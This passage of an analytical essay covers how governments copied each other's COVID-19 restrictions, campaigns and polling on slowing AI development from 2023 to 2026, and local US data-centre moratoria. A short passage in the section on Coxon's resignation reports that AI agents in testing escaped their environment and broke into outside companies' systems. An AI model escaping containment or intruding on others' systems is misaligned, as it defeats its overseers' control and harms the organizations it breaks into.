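Governments may have responded separately to the same alarming news rather than imitating one another. In the model, shared alarm raises *a* everywhere and lowers every threshold at once, while imitation raises *x*. Either could produce a sudden wave of restrictions.

The European dates rule out a third possibility, that each government waited for its own outbreak to reach a certain stage. In 11 of the countries that closed their schools, the epidemic had begun in February by Hunter and colleagues' definition, and the median closing date was 15 March. In ten others it began between 7 and 14 March, yet the median closing date was 13 March. The first group closed schools a median of 18 days after the epidemic began, and the second a median of only five. Governments were clearly watching events abroad, but they could have been reacting either to the spread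 of the virus or to other governments' restrictions.

Sebhatu and colleagues tried to use geography to separate the effect of worldwide news from that of imitation. Worldwide news reaches every government, whereas imitation should be strongest among neighbours. Adoption within a country's region did predict its timing better than adoption across the whole OECD, but the virus also spread between neighbours. Mistur, Givens and Matisoff (2020) partly avoid this problem in *Contagious COVID-19 Policies*. They found that governments also copied countries with similar politics or the same language, which need not be nearby, although people who share a language often share news too.

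Another approach is to measure the effect of a common signal directly. On 11 March the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic and called on every country to act. Within five days, 31 countries had closed their schools and 46 had cancelled public events. *Diffusion by Leadership* found that countries were more likely during those days to adopt the three measures WHO had recommended, even after allowing for how many others had already adopted them. Imitation still influenced the adoption of all three, as well as of travel restrictions, which WHO had advised against and on which its declaration had no measurable effect. This test cannot separate the effect of the declaration from that of other events that week, such as the American ban on travellers from most of Europe, also announced on 11 March.

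The best evidence that governments imitated each other comes from later in the pandemic. Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, followed OECD countries until March 2022 and found that governments copied their neighbours when the neighbours tightened restrictions but not when they relaxed them. If neighbours had moved together only because they faced the same danger, they should also have relaxed restrictions together as it passed. *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an article by one of the researchers for the free-market foundation ECAEF, adds that a typical change in neighbours' strictness had about twice the effect of a typical change in deaths at home.

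Governments can act alike without copying each other, though. *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that national pandemic plans already included school closures, so governments may have been following similar plans. Border closures were not in the plans, which makes them better evidence of imitation. A cleaner test would need a government that acted late for an unrelated reason, such as a constitutional dispute. If its neighbours also acted later than the danger they faced and the world news would predict, imitation would be the likely cause.

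Shared alarm probably led nearly every government to impose restrictions, but imitation helps explain why so many did so in the same week, including some with hardly any cases.

### How long the restrictions lasted

The French government planned its first lockdown for 15 days and kept it for eight weeks. Finland declared a state of emergency on 16 March 2020, switched to more targeted measures by May, and declared another emergency the following March. In autumn 2020, some eastern European governments that had acted early in the spring waited too long to bring their restrictions back, according to *What we learned from tracking every COVID-19 policy in the world*, by the team at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government that recorded the measures.

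The restrictions were temporary, unlike the end of foot-binding, because closing schools did not make it easier to keep them closed. ECAEF lists forces that delayed reopening, such as politicians' fear of looking inconsistent and the influence of experts whose prominence depended on the emergency. These forces kept some measures in place for months, but the burden of the restrictions kept growing. Most governments had dropped nearly all their restrictions by the end of 2022.

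Compliance declined too, though less than many people feared. Anna Petherick, a member of the Oxford team, and her colleagues found in surveys from 14 countries that people became less careful about keeping their distance during 2020, while more of them wore masks, which took much less effort. The political reaction was stronger. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 American states that had passed laws weakening the powers of public health officials, which left those states less able to impose such restrictions again.

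The Blavatnik School of Government team considers it clear that the restrictions slowed the virus on average, although Peru suffered badly despite strict rules. Hunter and colleagues linked limits on gatherings, school closures and the first business closures to fewer infections, but found no additional benefit from stay-at-home orders, perhaps the most intrusive measure. Governments introduced so many measures at nearly the same time that nobody can separate their effects with much confidence. Still, the finding illustrates the risk that governments copying each other quickly will adopt unnecessary measures along with useful ones.

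### The unfinished pandemic agreement

Governments also tried to use the experience to prevent future pandemics. On 20 May 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as the world's first. It is legally binding but has no means of forcing a government to comply. The United States had withdrawn from the negotiations that January, when it announced that it was leaving WHO.

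The agreement is not yet in force because the negotiators left its most disputed part for later. That part is an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it.

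WHO member states had hoped to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2026 but missed that date. In September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover and what laboratories and databases would have to do, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Third World Network. Some delegations told the group that there was no reason to rush. In November, governments again promised to finish, this time by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after the lockdowns.

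The same governments took two weeks to restrict their own citizens but have needed years to agree on obligations to each other. A school closure protected people at home whatever neighbouring countries did, whereas a country that shares a virus sample depends on other countries to share the vaccine later, perhaps when those countries are short of it themselves.

### What an AI disaster might change

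Some people who want restraint on AI expect a visible disaster to bring it about. March 2020 partly supports that hope, since alarm led democracies and dictatorships alike to impose restrictions within weeks. But the harm from Covid-19 was visible, governments already had a response available, and each government benefited from acting even if others did not.

An AI system that caused many deaths would attract attention. Visible harm mattered in 2020 as well. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, with legal duties attached, but few governments did much about it until people were dying in large numbers outside China. However, the cause of an AI disaster might be much less clear than the cause of a Covid death, and investigators could take months to decide whether to blame the system, its developer or its user. The virus also kept killing more people every day until governments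 acted, whereas an AI incident might be over before ministers met, which would remove much of the pressure to act.

The response would also be less familiar. Quarantine is centuries old, and China had just shown that a lockdown could stop the virus. After an AI incident, a government could quickly order a company to withdraw the system involved. To stop the development of more powerful systems, it would have to decide which training runs to halt and how to check that they had stopped, and no government has much practice at either. Frightened governments tend to use the tools they already trust, as they did when they imposed travel bans against WHO's advice. If the first government to act chose a weak or irrelevant measure, others might copy it.

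The third condition is the least likely to hold. A government can protect its own people by banning a dangerous product, just as a town can spare its residents the noise of a data centre by refusing to host one, whatever other towns do. Rules on how people use AI could therefore spread quickly after an incident. But a country that halts its own AI development is still exposed to systems that others build, and may fall behind economically and militarily.

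In the earlier model, this means a is small. With a at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is 113 percent, so a government would not act even if all the others had. The threshold is lower if part of the cost comes from losing ground to rivals, since that part shrinks as the rivals stop too. If it accounts for 6 of the 10 units of cost and disappears once everyone has stopped, the threshold becomes 64 percent. Governments would then be in an assurance game, and a disaster would help mainly by making them willing to negotiate a joint halt.

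Governments would not stay willing to act for long after an AI disaster. WHO's members decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement only in December 2021, nearly two years after the first lockdowns, and most of the urgency had gone by the time they adopted it. Anyone hoping to secure a lasting international limit on AI after a disaster would need to have the text, the method of verification and a group of willing governments ready beforehand.

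## Public opinion and the campaign to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

Campaigners for restraint on AI acted before any disaster occurred. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, an American non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In YouGov polls that April, 58 to 61 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some AI development. No leading developer paused, and in July Musk announced a new AI company.

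### From a pause to a prohibition

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. The statement did not commit them to anything specific, so they gave up little by signing. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) regrets having welcomed an earlier letter that called for a pause. He thinks the letter weakened the one-sentence statement, because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who raises the danger, as though they all wanted an immediate pause.

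In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that fell between the two. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely. Work on ordinary AI products could continue. Early signatories included Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama. More than 32,000 people signed within days.

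The organizers said they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, a poll that gave players something close to common knowledge led most groups to abandon a norm that nobody wanted any more.

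The statement could not work as directly, because most signatories weren't building superintelligence and so had nothing to stop. The institute's own poll also found that 64 percent of Americans supported its position and only 5 percent wanted to carry on as before, so opposition was not hidden. Common knowledge could mainly help politicians, who might learn that it was safe to speak out, and employees of AI companies, who might learn that their colleagues shared their doubts.

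Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement was pleasant to sign only because it didn't explain how a prohibition would work. He feared that stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global authority with dangerous powers. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they care and make plans afterwards. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is much easier to restrict.

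The statement's vagueness probably helped it attract both Bannon and Rice. But nobody can tell from the 64 percent how many Americans would accept a particular ban if it meant, for example, inspections of data centres or slower progress in medicine.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he urged other employees to rethink their work.

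Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the first post had more than 115 million views within a day. It had 169 million within a week. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI over safety in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

Those two comparisons come from Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). He argued that Coxon had said much the same as earlier critics, so the difference must lie mainly in the circumstances. Fortune's journalists used generative AI for their research, which is one reason to check the details.

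The warnings were less alike than Lichtenberg suggested. Leike complained that OpenAI had neglected safety in favour of "shiny products". Sharma wrote in a letter that the world was in peril from a "whole series of interconnected crises", including bioterrorism. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* describes the letter as cryptic. Coxon described the danger more bluntly than either of them, so his wording may explain part of the difference.

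The audience was also smaller than the number of views. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several, but Lichtenberg wrote of "over 100 million accounts" and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) referred to more than 100 million people. Most of these views were of the opening post, which didn't mention extinction. On 10 September, that post had about 150 million views, while the later post about AI killing everyone had 24.1 million, as shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026).

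Some critics questioned Coxon himself. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could be so sure after "six weeks on the job". Coxon told Mills that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety but worried about what competition would lead it to do. His short stay makes him a weaker witness to Anthropic's conduct, but it doesn't weaken his account of what researchers at both companies believe, because several of them confirmed it.

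### Why this warning spread

Three conditions had changed since the earlier resignations.

| Resignation | Views | AI agents had recently broken into outside systems | Most Americans opposed local data centres | Colleagues agreed in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | No | Mildly |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | No | Only just | Not prominently |
| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million | Yes | Yes | Strongly |

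Coxon favoured the first explanation. Asked why people had listened to him, he said it was "basically a question of timing" (Gizmodo, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*). That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents run by Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organizations' systems. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, also thought these incidents had prepared the public, and that people outside the industry had started to feel they should perhaps care about AI.

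The second explanation is anger about data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. According to Lichtenberg, several polls found that opposition to them became the majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 77 percent of respondents in one poll were worried about higher electricity prices. Many people therefore already disliked AI companies and had a reason to share a post attacking them. But the evidence is circumstantial, because nobody has shown that the people who shared the post were the ones who objected to data centres.

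Third, colleagues backed Coxon up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted his reply less than eight hours after Coxon began his thread, so it came early enough to help the post spread.

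In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) considers this the main cause and writes that earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies. In fact, Altman replied to Leike in 2024 that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. But no one as senior as Hubinger had answered a resignation with a numerical estimate of the risk of human extinction. The endorsement may also have been partly a result of the post's success, since a post that is already spreading attracts more replies.

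All three conditions changed at about the same time, so comparing the three resignations doesn't show the effect of each condition. In July 2026, after the first OpenAI escape, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of pacing AI development. All three conditions were largely in place by then, yet Lichtenberg judged the political response weaker than the response to Coxon, so the conditions were not enough on their own, though they may have been necessary.

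Lichtenberg's last explanation can account for this. In 1999 Timur Kuran, whose theory of hidden preferences explains surprise revolutions, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what they called an availability cascade. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Once someone voices a fear in public, others recall it more easily and find it more plausible, so some of them repeat it. Others join in because they don't want to look ignorant or uncaring. The cascade works equally well for true and false warnings, and a trivial event can start it.

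An experiment published in 2006 by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts shows how much luck such a loop can introduce. About 14,000 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the titles. The rest were split into eight separate groups and saw how often others in their group had downloaded each song. In those groups, the hits were bigger and differed from group to group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the others. If September 2026 could run again, Coxon's post might reach a few million people, and a different warning might become famous a month later.

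The post also involved some planning. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread began, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Lambert noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns of similar dangers, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. But people who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper first, and few of them reach a million readers.

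The incidents and the anger about data centres probably made it likely that some warning would spread widely in 2026. Which warning spread, and how far, depended a good deal on chance. If that is right, more incidents would make another such moment likely, though nobody could plan when it would happen.

### From words to conduct

Coxon wrote that executives expressed fear in private but chose their words in public to sound sensible, which is close to what Kuran calls preference falsification. After he and Hubinger spoke out, staff at several companies did too, as Kuran's model would predict. But the executives' fears had never been completely hidden. The heads of three companies had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, and Coxon himself said that anyone could look up their public statements.

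The episode made it easier for employees to say that their work might be catastrophic, but they kept doing it. In the revolutions Kuran describes, people who reveal their real views also change sides. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published an essay about pacing AI development, but did not propose to stop training new models.

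A public scare can produce restraint quickly when the people who are afraid can withhold something. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989, the television programme 60 Minutes told Americans that Alar could give children cancer. Shoppers bought fewer apples, and by June the manufacturer had stopped selling Alar for use on food. Growers could manage without it, and shoppers could easily put pressure on them by buying other fruit, whereas sharing a post about AI takes no revenue from an AI company.

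### Did Americans change their minds?

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. The questions below are slightly shortened.

| Pollster and dates | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
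| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should AI companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
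| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The wording of the question makes a large difference. CBS and Quinnipiac asked about a week apart whether companies should slow down or stop, and their results differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac gave respondents a reason to slow down, namely that nobody had yet evaluated the systems' safety, while CBS gave none. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop altogether, compared with 12 percent in the CBS poll.

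Only the Fox poll came before Coxon's resignation. The Economist's figure nine months later was 12 points higher, more than sampling error would explain. But the questions and methods differed, so the polls can't show that his warning changed many minds.

Earlier polls suggest that most Americans already agreed with him about the pace. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8 percent to speed it up. That is within the range of the 2026 results. The Pew Research Center has asked for years, in the same words, whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The "more concerned" share rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was still 50 percent in 2025. Opinion seems to have changed most in 2023,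 and that change did not bring about restraint.

Republicans and Democrats may have moved apart recently. They were about equally concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey. In January 2026, Fox found a 10-point gap on whether AI was moving too fast, and by autumn the gap was 22 to 27 points. Across the three questions about speed, Republican agreement that AI was moving too fast stayed between 54 and 59 percent, while Democratic agreement rose from 64 percent to 76 and then 82. Any rise in agreement in 2026 was probably mostly among Democrats.

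President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in mid-September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Democrats used his position against his party in the midterm elections. That risks giving restraint a party label, which was enough to stop a cascade in Ehret and colleagues' experiment. By October the issue had not become completely partisan. Two of the three pollsters who published party figures that autumn found that most Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risks Coxon described "scary as hell".

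Salience, the importance people attach to an issue compared with others, may have changed more than opinion. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most powerful AI systems. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls asking AI safety experts about a pause in 2023, when the idea had just polled well. They told her that the public supported it but didn't care much about it. Barely three years later, she writes, Americans ranked the danger of AI above abortion and guns.

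But they may have a different danger in mind. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that in a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. Job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance ranked higher, and a politician could respond to all three without limiting how powerful AI becomes.

### Counting the committed

Far more than a quarter of Americans tell pollsters that they want to slow AI down, but the naming experiment's threshold of about 25 percent applies only to people who act on their view. Coxon gave up a job and shares for his opinion, but it wasn't clear what the equivalent would be for most people who read his post. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon hadn't told people what to do. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models,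 but readers could not impose one.

A rough estimate of the active minority can start with the number of people who have taken any action. The signatures and reposts below come from people worldwide, so the shares given for the United States are upper limits.

| Action | People | Share of the US population |
|---|---|---|
| Marched in San Francisco against the AI race, March 2026 | 200 at most | 0.00006% |
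| Signed the superintelligence statement in its first days | 32,000 | Under 0.01% |
| Reposted Coxon's opening post | 164,000 | Under 0.05% |
| Chenoweth's 3.5 percent | 12 million | 3.5% |

These actions take very different amounts of effort. Reposting takes a second, while marching meant a trip to San Francisco. Some committed people do none of these things and instead write to politicians or turn down jobs at AI companies. Even if there were ten times as many committed people as reposts, they would make up less than half a percent of Americans.

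The 3.5 percent in the last row is a popular target among activists. It comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who worked with Maria Stephan on a data set of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or create a new state. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed when at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak.

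Chenoweth has since warned against treating the threshold as a law. Later data included two campaigns that passed it and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, where foreign troops helped the rulers survive. Few campaigns have been that large, so the rule depends on a small number of cases, and most successful campaigns were smaller. The organizers of past campaigns also weren't aiming for a number, and a movement that gathers a crowd just to reach one might lack the organization that made those campaigns effective. A very large crowd may also be a sign that a government has already lost its support.

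The rule fits AI poorly. The campaigns in the data set aimed to change who governed a single country, whereas restraint on AI requires several governments and companies to follow the same policy. Mobilizing 12 million people would also be extraordinary for a cause like this one. The "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025, among the largest in American history, drew an estimated 5 to 7 million.

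Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation of why peaceful campaigns succeed may be more useful than the number. Large campaigns include people from many parts of society, so soldiers, officials and business owners are more likely to stop cooperating with the government. AI developers similarly depend on a few thousand researchers who would be hard to replace. If a quarter of them refused to train more powerful models, the work would slow. But a researcher who leaves alone mainly helps a rival catch up. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff kept going because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

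### Whether to build a mass movement

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, and its separate American counterpart think politicians will act only if many voters press them to. Elmore compares the cause to gay marriage, which almost no older person around her supported in 2000. She argues that people forget how unthinkable a change once seemed, and so underestimate how soon the next one could come. She cites Mitt Romney, the former Republican presidential candidate, as a sign of progress because he called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority".

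The comparison with gay marriage is more encouraging about the direction of opinion than about its speed. Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans supported gay marriage in 1996 and 60 percent in 2015, the year the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide. The change took 19 years, and the United States could make it without worrying about what rival countries did. Elmore also counted as a "partial pause" a White House decision to use export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable, but people could use a newer version by September.

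Protests that focus only on the risk of human extinction from AI draw few people. The San Francisco march in March 2026 attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, in a city known for its protests. The magazine Transformer therefore argues for an alliance with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that people are feeling these concerns now, and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Organized supporters would also help counter the industry's money. Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million.

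The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a broad movement would lose sight of the risk of extinction while trying to satisfy everyone. The demands that attract supporters, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. In his view, the AI safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and most voters' vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could damage both. More skilled politicians or companies could also take over the movement and use it for their own purposes.

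Relying on experts and private meetings has a weak record too. When researchers asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about their field's mistakes, excessive theorizing and insularity were among the most common answers. Climate scientists had credibility and majority support for decades, but it also took organized campaigns to make climate change a political issue.

Lambert raises a different objection. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure seriously. He fears that the attention to Coxon has pushed people towards extremes. Those who want faster progress may dismiss every safety measure as part of a mass delusion, which would leave little room for anyone who believes in the smaller risks but not the largest one. Republicans' answers hardly moved in the 2026 polls, so they do not yet show such a backlash.

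Violence could damage the campaign to slow AI. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about the existential risks of AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Many people on social media cheered the attack, but their reaction is a poor measure of how voters would respond to more attacks. In a 2020 study of the American civil rights era, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that nearby peaceful protests by black activists made white voters more likely to support the Democrats, while violent ones made them less likely to.

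Organizers can't control everyone who shares their fears, and staying silent would not make those fears go away. Transformer points out that decades of climate activism, often in apocalyptic language, have led to little violence against oil executives, and suggests that a movement gives angry people an alternative to violence. That is plausible if its members can see results. Opponents of data centres have achieved more than anyone else in the AI disputes, mostly by winning in front of town councils and county boards.

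## Local bans on data centres in the United States, 2025 and 2026

Policy has changed faster on data centres than on any other issue in the disputes over AI. In March 2025, Douglas County became the first place in Georgia to pause new data centres, for 90 days. By April 2026, the state had at least 24 such pauses. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 local restrictions in 445 counties from January 2017 to October 2026. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026. Most are moratoria, which stop new projects while officials write permanent rules.

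### From a few dozen to 603

Miklian took his list of restrictions from a public inventory by the legal researcher Michael Bommarito. The April 2026 edition, described in *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), had 222 entries. About 207 covered data centres, and the others covered uses such as cryptocurrency mining, battery storage and solar farms.

| Month | New moratoria in the inventory |
|---|---|
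| September 2025 | 15 |
| October 2025 | 5 |
| November 2025 | 8 |
| December 2025 | 15 |
| January 2026 | 22 |
| February 2026 | 30 |
| March 2026 | 30 |
| April 2026 | 45 |

A few of these bans were still proposals. Georgia had seven of the 15 in September, and Michigan and Ohio led most of the later growth.

Miklian's total implies that roughly 400 more moratoria followed between May and October, or nearly 70 a month. The true figure may be lower, because a systematic search from May to July probably also found older ones that the April edition had missed. But other evidence points to continued growth. GatherGov (2026), a company that tracks local government meetings, found that mentions of a "data center moratorium" rose every month through August, from almost none in mid-2025 to more than 800 a month.

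Totals depend heavily on how thoroughly the counter searches. In mid-2026 the National League of Cities knew of only 76 places that had attempted a moratorium or ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Even Miklian's 445 counties are only 14 percent of US counties, and he counts a county if a single town in it has acted.

State governments moved more slowly. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium, on data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) reports that she would have signed it if it had exempted a project at a former mill in the town of Jay. The Real News Network reports that the company behind that project later pulled out, and that Maine towns passed their own moratoria.

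New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June, also with a 20-megawatt limit. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it and instead issued a narrower executive order on 14 July. The order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Data centres asking to connect to the state's grid in May would have needed nearly 12 gigawatts in total, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). The pause is meant to be temporary, and in *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, Hochul's office also promised a framework to help towns earn millions from new data centres.

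### The November ballots

On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of towns and counties voted on questions about data centres. Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) gives the usual press count, while Miklian found that data centres lost all 42.

The one exception in the press count was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments in general, including data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Trapnell's list also includes a Wisconsin measure that requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Miklian counted only questions specifically about data centres, so he probably left out both. He also counted four Wilmington, Ohio, ballot questions separately.

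| Step | Measures | States |
|---|---|---|
| Press count | 41 | 10 |
| Leave out Harwood and the Wisconsin measure | 39 | 8 |
| Count Wilmington's four questions separately instead of as one | 42 | 8 |

The result matches Miklian's totals of 42 questions, 39 places and eight states. This is a reconstruction, but the two counts don't seem to differ on how anyone voted.

The side against data centres won between 60 and 88 percent of the vote, with a median of 77 percent. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match with results from the 2024 presidential election, 29 had voted Republican. Restrictions won 80 percent of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump had won 77 percent of the two-party vote, and 82 percent in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 65 percent. Opposition to data centres has not become a marker of party identity of the kind that stopped the change from spreading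 in Ehret and colleagues' experiment.

Many of these places voted because opponents had already organized there, so they were not a random sample. But they may not have been very unusual. Trapnell also cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

### What sets off a restriction

Miklian studied when counties adopt restrictions and whether they follow one another. He compiled 2,191 data centre projects from four public sources and matched them to the restrictions by county and month. For each month, he recorded whether each county without a restriction adopted its first one. He compared counties within the same month so that the national surge of 2026 would not distort the result.

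| Situation | Extra chance of a first restriction, per month | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| First six months after a project's announcement | 1.76 points | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| Next six months | 0.38 points | −0.2 to 1.0 |
| After the first year | 0.49 points | 0.0 to 0.9 |
| Three months after a neighbour acts, if both counties have the same opposition group | 5.76 points | −1.2 to 12.7 |
| Three months after a more distant county acts, if both have the same group | 1.41 points | −0.2 to 3.0 |

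The evidence for the announcement effect is fairly strong. An extra 1.76 percentage points a month adds up to roughly a 10 percent chance of a restriction over six months, compared with about 0.1 percent a month for the average county in the data set. But announcements explain only a small part of the wave of restrictions. Of the 445 counties with restrictions, 256 had no recorded project. Some of their officials may have heard about a project before it became public, while others were preparing for one that might never come.

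The evidence that counties follow their neighbours is weaker than Miklian's summary suggests. Counties adopted a restriction in five of the 54 monthly observations that followed action by a neighbour with the same opposition group. That is a far higher rate than usual, but the interval includes zero. Of the 430 first restrictions in this part of the study, 16 came within three months of action by another county, neighbouring or distant, with the same group. Even if the groups caused all 16, that would be less than 4 percent of the total.

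The records of these groups are also poor. Language models checked the source excerpts for a sample of 100 cases and found full support for the named group in only seven and partial support in ten. Other kinds of imitation could be common and not appear in these figures.

Miklian's design can't separate imitation from shared causes. Neighbouring counties often have the same electricity supplier and attract the same developers, so they may face similar proposals within weeks of each other. He compares counties within the same state and month, which removes the effect of statewide news but not of pressures that affect only part of a state.

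One of his own examples shows the difficulty. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused applications for data centres. Seven weeks later, the city of Waterloo in nearby Black Hawk County did the same. Waterloo may have been imitating Linn County, but its residents had also just learned that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

Comparing the wording of two towns' ordinances could turn up copied passages, which would show which town had read the other's text, but not whether the town that copied would have acted anyway.

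### Why a town can go first

A town that refuses a data centre gets most of the benefit itself. It avoids the noise and the strain on its water supply, whatever other towns do. Suppose a data centre would cause a town harm worth h and bring it tax revenue and other benefits worth t. Let p be the chance that a developer will propose one there, and m the cost of passing a moratorium, including lawyers' time and political risk. The town gains by passing one if:

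p(h − t) > m

A town can therefore gain from a moratorium even if no other town has one. But other towns' decisions can change p and m, which creates the reinforcing feedback. Suppose h − t is 10 and m is 2, so the town acts once p exceeds 20 percent. If a neighbour passes an ordinance first, the town's lawyer can copy the text, and its councillors can see that voters approved. That might reduce m to 1 and the threshold to 10 percent. The developer that the neighbour turned away may also look for a site in the town, which might raise p from 8 to 12 percent. The town would not have acted before, but it now does because p exceeds the lower threshold.

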